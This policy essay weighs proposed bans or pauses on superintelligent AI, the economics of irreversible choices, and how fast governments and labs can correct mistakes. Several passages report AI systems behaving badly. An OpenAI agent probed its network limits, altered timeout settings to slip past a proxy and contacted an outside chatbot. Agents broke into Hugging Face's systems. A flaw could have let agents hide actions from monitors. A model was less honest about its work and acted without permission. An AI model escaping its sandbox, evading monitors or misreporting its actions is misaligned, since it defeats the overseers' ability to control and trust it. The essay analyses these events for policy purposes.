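Anthropic has committed only to the first step, which it can take alone, so the part of the plan that would slow the industry down has no commitment yet. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law limits agreements between rivals, so the second step needs government support. The third depends on China.

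Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and hack, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

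Scher and colleagues argue against waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They say a halt has to come before companies have trained such a model. Otherwise governments would have to control how people run models as well as how companies train them. A late pause may be impossible to enforce, but researchers would have little to study if it started too early.

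Sanders has replied that someone driving towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. The comparison leaves out Amodei's reason for slowing down, which is to use the time for safety research. But the criticism is a good one if that research is unlikely to succeed in a year or two.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly backed Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). Neither statement commits a company to slow down. Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said the United States would keep its lead over China. Responding to Amodei's essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt international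 efforts to govern AI, as Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports. Chinese officials unsurprisingly saw the essay as confrontational, since Amodei wants to preserve America's lead while asking China to cooperate.

### Whether any of these plans is totalising

| Proposal | Stated scope? | End date or review? | Outside check? | A cost at which supporters would give it up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
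| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, but wide | For the pause, but not the ban | Courts and Congress | None named |
| British bill | Partly, as ministers can add precursors | For emergency orders and some rules, but not the ban | Courts and Parliament | None named |
| MIRI's agreement | Clear for training, vague for research | Conditions, but no date | The United States and China check each other | Partly |
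| Amodei's plan | Leading AI companies | No date | Outside evaluators | Probably the loss of America's lead |

None of these proposals gets four negative answers, so none is totalising by the earlier definition. MIRI's agreement does slightly better than the two bans at accounting for trade-offs, because Scher and colleagues want leaders to weigh the benefits of a shorter pause against those of a longer one. They also accept that leaders might one day have to compare the danger of a secret project with that of abandoning the agreement.

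Miotti's treaty has a clear scope once governments agree on a numerical limit, and the 20-year aim of *A Narrow Path* could set a date for review. Aguirre's plan is also fairly clear about what to prohibit, but how well it provides for outside checks depends almost entirely on who issues the licences.

MIRI's agreement is weakest on outside checks. As rivals, the United States and China would have good reasons to watch each other, but smaller countries would have little protection if the two agreed to use the system for their own advantage. Scher and colleagues concede that tracking researchers and centralising AI infrastructure could help authoritarian governments. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people with unrivalled power.

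That reply is weaker than it looks, because people can rule through a superintelligence only if it obeys them, and MIRI thinks nobody is likely to make one obey soon. On MIRI's view, continuing AI development would usually lead to extinction, which is a much better argument for the agreement than the danger of dictatorship.

### Whether governments could enforce a ban narrowly

Supporters of a ban say it would need little surveillance of ordinary people, because governments could monitor chip factories and data centres rather than personal laptops. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few factories can make. Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium.

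Narayanan and Kapoor object that falling costs would force governments to watch more and more people. Scher and colleagues accept the trend, and estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations to train today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and the coalition would no longer monitor anyone training it.

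The effect on small groups of chips is just as large. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only about 15 days to perform 10²². So a group of chips just small enough to escape inspection would be almost useless for prohibited training today, but after four years of normal progress it could produce an equally capable model in about two weeks.

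MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips because limits on computing become less effective as researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would monitor them mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that a single discovery can be worth years of steady progress. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, saved about as much computing as two average years of improvements.

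Each side is therefore partly right. Monitoring chips could remain a fairly narrow measure for a few years. But a lasting ban would require controlling ideas, which is harder to keep narrow because useful methods can come from neighbouring fields and AI systems can increasingly do the research themselves. If Amodei is right that AI is already building its successors, controls on training may no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their proposed agreement would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could undermine it.

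A ban in one country would delay advanced AI for less time than an international ban. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct American diplomats to seek an international ban, but its domestic pause would take effect without one. Casar says some people, including some in the technology industry, object to the bill for that reason.

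### Whether bold demands help or harm smaller measures

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Their three survey experiments, published in *PNAS* in 2025, had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

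The experiments are large and Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, so this is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. Its main limit is that people can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature with limited time for hearings can work on two bills. The participants also read only a few headlines, while officials may hear the same warning for years.

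Bold demands might even help more moderate ones. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when the more extreme part of a movement changes how people see the rest. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 participants, using imaginary groups that campaigned for animal rights or against climate change. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics such as destroying property. The contrast made the moderate group seem less extreme, even though its description was the same.

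A survey about a real campaign had a similar result. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The change was small, and the survey could not fully separate the effect of the protests from that of other events.

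Neither result applies straightforwardly to an AI ban. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics produced the effect, but a radical agenda pursued by moderate means did not. Sanders and Casar have a radical aim, but introducing a bill is a conventional tactic. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect the bill to help milder ones.

Events in Congress are compatible with a flank effect but don't establish one. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, Common Dreams reports. Given that timing, the proposed ban can hardly have caused the smaller bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, later praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more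 measured approach". A moderate group might benefit from that kind of contrast. In Britain, more than 125 parliamentarians have backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, compared with the 70 or so who signed the letter supporting a ban.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues gives a further reason to doubt that alarm backfires. It combined the results of 127 papers on messages designed to frighten people, covering more than 27,000 participants. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. A typical person who saw such a message ended up further in that direction than about 61% of people in the comparison groups. The researchers found no conditions in which the messages backfired. The messages worked better when they told people how to deal with the danger, and when they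 asked for a single action instead of a lasting change of habit.

A stricter review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues in 2013 found that threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to do something effective. This partly supports Weick, who thought alarm is useful mainly to people who know how to respond. A campaign for a ban tells people what to ask for, but most of these studies concern personal health, where people can get vaccinated or stop smoking without having to persuade Congress or the Chinese government.

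Polls suggest that the idea of a ban is popular, though much depends on the question. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said that companies should not develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never develop it. That figure includes people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing, so it is better evidence of support for some kind of delay than for the Sanders–Casar ban. A 2026 AP-NORC poll on a more familiar issue, AI's environmental impact, found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned, up from 41% a year earlier, and that Democrats accounted for much of the rise.

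Survey experiments usually leave out party politics, which may matter more than anything they measure. Two leading progressives sponsor the ban, a Republican president opposes it, and the Los Angeles Times thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Voters who like the idea in a poll may reject it once they connect it with the other party. But the parties are also divided internally. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, attended the same conference on AI as Sanders, and the two men have joined in opposing data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Such shared concerns might lead members of both parties to accept a narrower measure, even if few Republicans would vote for a new federal department.

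## Reversible and irreversible choices

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence and their critics both warn of mistakes that nobody could undo. Supporters fear an AI takeover, while critics fear that an agency or world body will gain control over computing and never give it up. Economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s, at first mostly those affecting wild land. They found that waiting can be right even when going ahead looks worthwhile on average, but only under certain conditions.

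### What makes a choice irreversible

In one sense every choice is irreversible, because time runs only one way. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, nobody can go back and use the oil in those years, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Irreversibility is more useful as a measure of how much it would cost, and how long it would take, to restore the earlier state. Sunstein suggests a continuum instead of a sharp line. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes "many gradations of irreversibility" and gives the example of farmers who clear a primary forest. They can't get it back, but a secondary forest may grow there and look much the same, with a different ecology.

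*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes effects that fade once people stop causing them from effects that last until somebody actively reverses them. The ozone layer is slowly recovering now that factories have almost stopped making CFCs, but a species hunted to extinction doesn't return. In politics, it also matters who would have to reverse the effect. A law may look easy to repeal, but the people who gained power from it may be able to block the repeal.

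An irreversible loss calls for caution only if it is also serious. Sunstein remarks that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but does not call for a special principle to prevent it.

### The value of waiting to learn

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest when nobody yet knows what the forest is worth. Clearing it would also remove the chance to decide later with better information, and they argued that this loss should count against logging now. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) discussed a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

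Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains it with a two-period example. A decision-maker who goes ahead in the first period is committed for both, while one who holds back can choose again in the second period, after learning the truth.

Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it produces a benefit of 10 in each period of use. If it isn't, deploying it at any time causes a loss of 100.

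- Deploying now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.
- Waiting one period to learn the truth, and then deploying only if the technology is safe, has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Deploying now has an expected value of 8, so it looks better than never deploying. Waiting is better still, because it gives up an expected benefit of 9 in the first period but avoids an expected harm of 10. A conventional cost-benefit analysis that compared deploying now with never deploying would not show this.

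Traeger's rule is to act now only if the expected value of acting exceeds the whole value of being able to act later. That value is what people gain by learning plus what a later start would be worth if they learned nothing. Here the second part is zero, because with one period left and no new information, deploying would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and it would be better not to deploy. Learning is therefore worth 9, which is more than the 8 expected from deploying now.

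The result changes easily:

| Situation | Deploy now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake is permanent, and waiting reveals the truth | 8 | 9 | Wait |
| People can undo a mistake at a loss of 20 | 16 | 9 | Deploy |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 8 | 0 | Deploy |
| A rival deploys meanwhile, and any harm reaches everyone | 8 | −1 | Deploy |

In the second row, a mistake leads to a loss of 20 instead of 100, so deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16. Deploying now is better as long as the loss from undoing a mistake is less than 90, so waiting is better only if a mistake would be very hard to reverse.

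The third row is an extreme case, since most tests teach people something. If a test catches a share *q* of dangerous technologies and never raises a false alarm, waiting avoids an expected harm of 10*q* but still gives up a benefit of 9. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the test catches more than 90% of dangerous technologies. Westover and Sheffield's doubt about whether anyone can measure a model's danger therefore applies to pauses as well as inspections. A pause would have little option value if nobody improved the tests during it.

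In the last row, waiting gives up the first period's benefit without avoiding the harm, so waiting is worth 9 − 10 = −1. Even a 10% chance that the rival will go ahead is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting. But if the rival faces the same figures, both would rather wait, provided each is sure the other will. An agreement between them could then be fairly stable, unless going first brought an expected gain of more than 1.

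If the possible harm were 1,000 instead of 100, deploying now would have an expected value of −82, and it would be right to hold back even if nobody ever learned anything more. People who think AI is very dangerous and fairly likely to go wrong therefore don't need option value to argue against deploying it. Option value matters most to those who think AI is probably worth having but are unsure when to deploy it.

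Few estimates of option value exist for real cases, and none exist for AI. In research on Costa Rican forests that the OECD chapter cites, option value justified more conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a small survey about a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the value people placed on learning more before committing amounted to over 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water.

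### Adopting a technology while learning about it

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning from one decision to a whole economy. In its model, each of many sectors can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If so, a disaster occurs at an unknown date, and some of the sectors that adopted the technology can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's productivity, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

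A sector should switch to a new technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss, which is *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *K*. Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a harmful technology causes its disaster, *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and *K* is the value of everything it would then lose. If *η* were zero, the expected loss would also be zero, and the sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive.

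Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance that the technology is harmful. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, that chance starts at 20%, and a harmful technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. They also assume that the damage is one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back.

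If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Under their formula, only about 3% of sectors have switched after 20 years, and 29% after 30.

If growth rises to 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and because so much of its benefit lies in the distant future that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This result holds only when the possible damage exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

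Without regulation, companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A separate tax rate for each sector's use of the technology could correct both problems if regulators knew the damage in each sector. A single rate for every sector would slow adoption but couldn't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors choose freely while the government bars the most dangerous ones from using the technology until a set date.

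This is a good argument for gradual adoption but a weaker one for gradual regulation, because the sandbox includes a temporary ban for some sectors. The figures of 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as forecasts, since the inputs are mostly guesses and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution. The model also covers only the use of a technology, so it leaves out damage done during testing, such as the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face.

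The model's most doubtful assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), by the economist Joshua Gans, calls this "lab learning". It also considers the opposite case, in which harms show up only when the technology is used, and the chance of noticing them rises with the share of the economy that has adopted it.

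Suppose fully adopting a technology yields a benefit of 10 per period, but there is a 40% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case it also does 30 of damage per period. The expected value of one period is 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2. If people can stop after a one-period trial, they will continue only if the technology proved safe, so the expected value of two periods is −2 + 0.6 × 10 = 4. If they can't stop, it is −4, so the trial is worthwhile only if people can reverse it.

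If there is a 30% chance of harm and the choice can't be reversed, the best plan on Gans's assumptions is partial adoption, at about 58% in the first period. This plan is worth about 3, compared with 2 for adopting everywhere at once. Holding off completely and then adopting everywhere is worth only 1, because nobody learns anything in the meantime. So partial adoption can be right even when people learn nothing by waiting, as long as they have a fair chance of noticing the harm in a limited trial.

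Learning from use works badly when harm appears late, as it did with CFCs. In an article for Business and Finance, Gans also mentions leaded petrol, which poisoned people for decades before governments banned it.

A limited trial could combine the two kinds of learning. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either allow an AI system's immediate release or require an experiment first, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that a tax on expected harm can't achieve the same result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe. Their scheme suits a medical chatbot fairly well but is less suitable for a system that might escape, because a trial is reversible only while the system stays inside it, which OpenAI's system failed to do in July.

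### When the precaution is irreversible too

Option value can also favour acting early. Sunstein discusses an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle", under which regulators should pay extra to avoid a permanent loss while they learn more. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this as "paying a premium to freeze the status quo". Judge Richard Posner similarly argued for modest cuts in greenhouse gases. Because these gases stay in the atmosphere for so long, cutting some emissions now gives us the option of stopping global warming later at a lower cost.

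Leaving a forest alone preserves the choice of what to do with it, whereas doing nothing about climate change gradually removes options. Both sides of the AI debate can claim to be keeping options open because they disagree about which of these cases AI resembles. People who want to wait before building a powerful model see the model as the irreversible step, while people who want to wait before passing a law see the law as that step. When a government postpones regulation, the situation still changes, because companies continue to build and release models.

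But precautions cause irreversible losses too. A power company that installs equipment to cut emissions can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. A country that gives up coal may build nuclear plants, which have permanent hazards of their own. Sunstein concludes that regulators usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and must compare how likely and how large the losses are on each side. For climate change, he thinks the comparison favours large cuts in emissions.

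A pause in AI needs the same comparison. A long halt could leave half-built data centres useless and break up research teams, including safety teams. Some of this is the response risk that Cremer and Kemp describe in *Democratising Risk*. The most serious response risk is a precaution that permanently removes people's power to change course.

Sunstein also describes a kind of irreversibility that has little to do with options. People who mourn an extinct species feel that they have lost something unique that no payment can replace. Many people would say the same about humanity's ability to govern itself, and would object to treating its loss as a fraction of the loss from extinction, as the earlier comparison of catastrophe and tyranny did. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which policy to choose, because both an AI takeover and a permanent tyranny would destroy that ability.

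### Which steps are hardest to undo

The table lists the steps from hardest to easiest to undo. The order is a judgement, and the details of a particular law or technology could change it.

| Step | Side | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control to AI systems that can overpower people | AI | Nobody would have the power to do it |
| A world authority that controls all armed force | Governance | Revolt or collapse from within |
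| Power over AI concentrated in a few hands | AI | Courts or voters stronger than those who hold it |
| Publishing a dangerous model's weights | AI | Deleting every copy, or waiting for the model to become harmless |
| Depending on AI for essential work | AI | Years or decades of rebuilding skills and staff |
| Broad surveillance powers | Governance | Repeal, and destruction of the data already collected |
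| A badly drafted statute | Governance | An amendment, often after several years |
| Benefits lost during a pause | Governance | Ending the pause, though past losses remain |

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, counts autonomous agents that act without alignment among AI's "one-way doors", but a loss of control is irreversible only in the worst cases, when the AI can prevent people from regaining it. Hugging Face stopped the agents that broke into its systems, and nobody had to shut down the internet to do so.

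A world authority comes next because no outside country could oppose it or offer refuge to its critics. People would still run it, and they might quarrel, reform it or lose power, so the chance of reversing it would be slim but better than after an AI takeover. Weaker international bodies are much easier to leave. Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016 and left in 2020. An AI treaty that punished withdrawal with sanctions or force would be harder to escape than the European Union but easier than a world authority.

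Makrehchi lists concentrated control over computing power, data and platforms among AI's most significant risks. Governments have broken up powerful companies before. The American government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company's break-up took effect ten years later. The break-up worked because the state was stronger than the company. If a company or a president controlled AI systems that could replace soldiers and police officers, a court order might achieve nothing, and that control could become as permanent as a world authority.

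A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers. Meta's requests to take the files down didn't stop people from passing on copies. Publishing weights is therefore practically irreversible, although its effects may fade. An old model becomes less useful for hacking as companies repair the flaws it can find. Instructions for making a dangerous virus would stay useful for much longer, so the danger of publishing depends on what the model can do.

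Dependence on AI is easier to reverse early than later. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools use chatbots, stopping may be impossible even if the chatbots clearly harm learning. "Impossible" is probably too strong, since schools in several countries have banned smartphones after allowing them for years. But a power company that no longer employed anyone able to run the grid without AI would need more than a few months to stop using it.

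A legislature can end surveillance powers by an ordinary vote, but secrecy can delay that vote, as it did with the bulk collection of American phone records. Repeal doesn't erase what officials have learned about people. These powers would belong much higher in the table if a government used them to keep its opponents from winning elections.

Badly drafted statutes are usually less permanent than critics fear, as the fate of Colorado's AI law and of American limits on encryption suggests. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on preparing governments to regulate AI, Winter and Bullock nonetheless warn that acting too early could lock in poor rules. They recommend definitions that regulators can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Such definitions would make mistakes easier to correct, but they could also help regulators widen their own powers.

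The benefits lost to a pause rank at the bottom because they resume when it ends, although for someone who dies waiting for a treatment, the loss is total. If AI would otherwise save a million lives a year, a five-year pause would lead to five million deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about a sixteenth of a percentage point to save as many lives as were lost. That is a small reduction for anyone who thinks the risk is around 10%, but a pause that taught researchers nothing and merely postponed the danger might not achieve it. A permanent pause would be different because the losses would keep growing.

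### How small steps become permanent

Irreversibility is a reason for caution about any step that people could not take back. It isn't an argument for or against regulation in general, because the steps at the top of the table come from both sides. A government that fears an AI takeover has good reason to stop a dangerous training run, but equally good reason not to create a permanent world police force to do it.

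Irreversibility does not always favour small steps either. Suppose a country's hospitals let AI take over the work of 5% of their remaining radiologists each year. The hospitals could reverse any one year's cut by rehiring the people who had just left. But after 14 years more than half of the radiologists would be gone, and many of them would have retired or forgotten their skills. Training replacements could take ten years or more, with fewer people left to teach them. Managers who reviewed each step separately might approve all 14 without deciding to make the hospitals dependent on AI. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen in much the same way across a whole society.

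Governments can build up surveillance in the same way, creating a new database one year and allowing it to be linked to another the next. Each measure may be modest and easy to repeal, but officials, suppliers and police forces come to rely on the combined system. Reviewers who look only at the latest measure will miss this reliance. They need to assess how hard it would be to undo all the measures so far, and whether it is getting harder.

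When a choice is becoming harder to reverse, a firm limit may protect people's ability to change course better than another cautious step would. For example, hospitals that use AI to read scans could require that enough radiologists stay in regular practice to take over if the AI failed. They would pay those salaries every year, and in most years the expense would look like a waste.

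## How time pressure changes the choice

A reversible mistake still does lasting harm if people run out of time to correct it. A correction cycle is the time they need to notice an error, decide on a remedy and put it into effect. The number of corrections available is roughly the time left divided by the length of one cycle. If AI were two years from the point where mistakes become permanent, a government that needed six months for each correction could make four, while one that needed three years could make none and would have to get its first attempt right.

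### Correction cycles in practice

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce it against general-purpose models until August 2026, five years and four months later. OpenAI completed a much shorter cycle that autumn. On 20 September, one of its agents was searching for obscure information without internet access in a training exercise. When its searches failed, it began probing its network restrictions, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. A proxy blocked its first attempt to reach a public chatbot. The agent changed its timeout settings, got through, tested the chatbot with a simple question about France, and then sent 18 requests for help with the task.

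OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings that let them reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network controls and resumed training on 1 October.

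The table shows how many full cycles of different lengths fit into the time left. It includes two intermediate cases: California's SB 53, which took about a year from introduction to taking effect, and the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which amended the AI Act about eight months later.

| Route | Length of cycle | 1 year left | 2 years left | 3 years left | 13 years left |
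|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September repairs | 11 days | 33 | 66 | 99 | 431 |
| Digital Omnibus | 8 months | 1 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| SB 53 | 1 year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| AI Act, up to enforcement against general-purpose models | 64 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With two years left, a process as slow as the AI Act's would not finish one cycle, while OpenAI could in theory finish dozens. But this comparison favors OpenAI, because a company can change its own systems without anyone's consent, while a legislature has to hear from the people a law will affect. The AI Act was also the first law of its kind, and later amendments can be faster.

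A repair may also leave the underlying problem in place. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It strengthened network controls and monitoring during the pause, then restarted smaller projects before larger ones, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. Its new procedures called for an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and a halt if staff could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Yet in September an agent got past the network controls, the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took two and a half hours after the alert to stop the run.

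OpenAI therefore needed two rounds of repairs between Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and 1 October, or about one every 38 days. At that rate, two years would allow about 19 rounds instead of 66. Outsiders can't yet confirm how good the repairs were. METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

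The problem also changes during a cycle. Anthropic estimates that the length of the tasks its models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows by about 6% in 11 days and quadruples in the eight months it took to amend the AI Act. AI can also speed up some corrections. Agents did much of the searching for flaws during OpenAI's pause, but AI does less to speed up a parliamentary vote.

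### How much time there may be

Forecasts from late 2026 differ by more than a decade, partly because they concern different events. In June, Anthropic published a report on its progress towards recursive self-improvement. According to Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company's typical engineer was producing eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80% of the company's code. Goldstein estimates that the next breakthrough, a model that might escape human control, is perhaps two years away. Code is an imperfect measure of research, though, because a team can write eight times as much code without making discoveries eight times as fast.

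Google DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration in its AI research in October. It surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked an internal index based on 92 tests. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human input. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30% faster than the previous 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six months of data could easily be too little to reveal a moderate acceleration.

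Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities. Google had released several more models by then, so the situation may have changed since October. But Kavukcuoglu had a commercial reason to sound optimistic, and the October report contains more evidence than an interview does.

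Other forecasts are bolder. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In a video quoted by Buntz in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, Patel said AI could match the best AI researchers within "a couple of years", and possibly a couple of months. Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*.

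The researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil's forecast is the most cautious of these, but it still implies a one in five chance that a law as slow as the AI Act would come too late. If full automation takes until 2040, governments may have time for two such laws or a dozen state laws. They have to choose policies without knowing how much time they have, so they need some that can take effect within months and others they can drop if the danger is further away.

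### The Collingridge dilemma

More time helps only if people know what to correct. The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change a technology only while its effects are still hard to foresee. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The dilemma also applied to nuclear weapons.

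There may be a period when people know enough to write a good rule and can still enforce it. That period lasted decades for cars, but for AI it might last only a year or two, less time than most legislation takes. Amodei mentions the dilemma in his June essay to explain why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. If the period is that short, lawmakers have to start drafting before they know exactly what the law should contain.

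Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies whose errors people can find quickly and correct easily. OpenAI caught problems early in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it planned to release soon after GPT-6 Astra. Tests showed that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it sometimes acted without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release, as Mowshowitz describes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This was easy to do because no customers depended on the model yet. Withdrawing it after a year of use in hospitals and banks would have been much harder.

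### Small policies that are hard to reverse

Climate policy has faced a deadline for decades, so its scholars have thought about this problem for longer. Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, call a problem "super wicked" if it has four features:

1. Time is running out.
2. The people trying to solve the problem also cause it.
3. No central authority has enough power to deal with it.
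4. Governments put too little weight on the future, even when they know the danger.

The deadline makes ordinary political defeat more serious. American reformers failed to pass universal health care in 1993, but they could try again under President Barack Obama. When reformers lose a vote on climate change, the damage may already be done by the time they try again.

AI has all four features if the shorter forecasts are right. The companies that build the most powerful models also employ many of the people trying to make them safe, and no international body can order both American and Chinese companies to stop. The second feature applies somewhat differently to AI than to climate change. Nearly everyone contributes to climate change, while only a few companies train the strongest models, so a government has far fewer parties to regulate.

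Levin and colleagues illustrate the fourth feature with a smoker who, on Monday, pays someone to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, because she knows she won't trust herself by then. AI companies have the same difficulty with promises, because a promise is a weak restraint if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

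Levin and colleagues don't think the answer is one huge policy. A "big bang" measure that requires everyone to change at once usually fails to win enough support, and if it does pass, the shock can make people resist or ignore it. The next government may also reverse it. President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, for example. Levin and colleagues recommend "progressive incrementalism", in which small policies build on one another until they produce a large change. They would ask three questions about each policy:

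- What would make it hard to reverse straight away?
- What would make its first supporters more committed over time?
- What would bring in new supporters?

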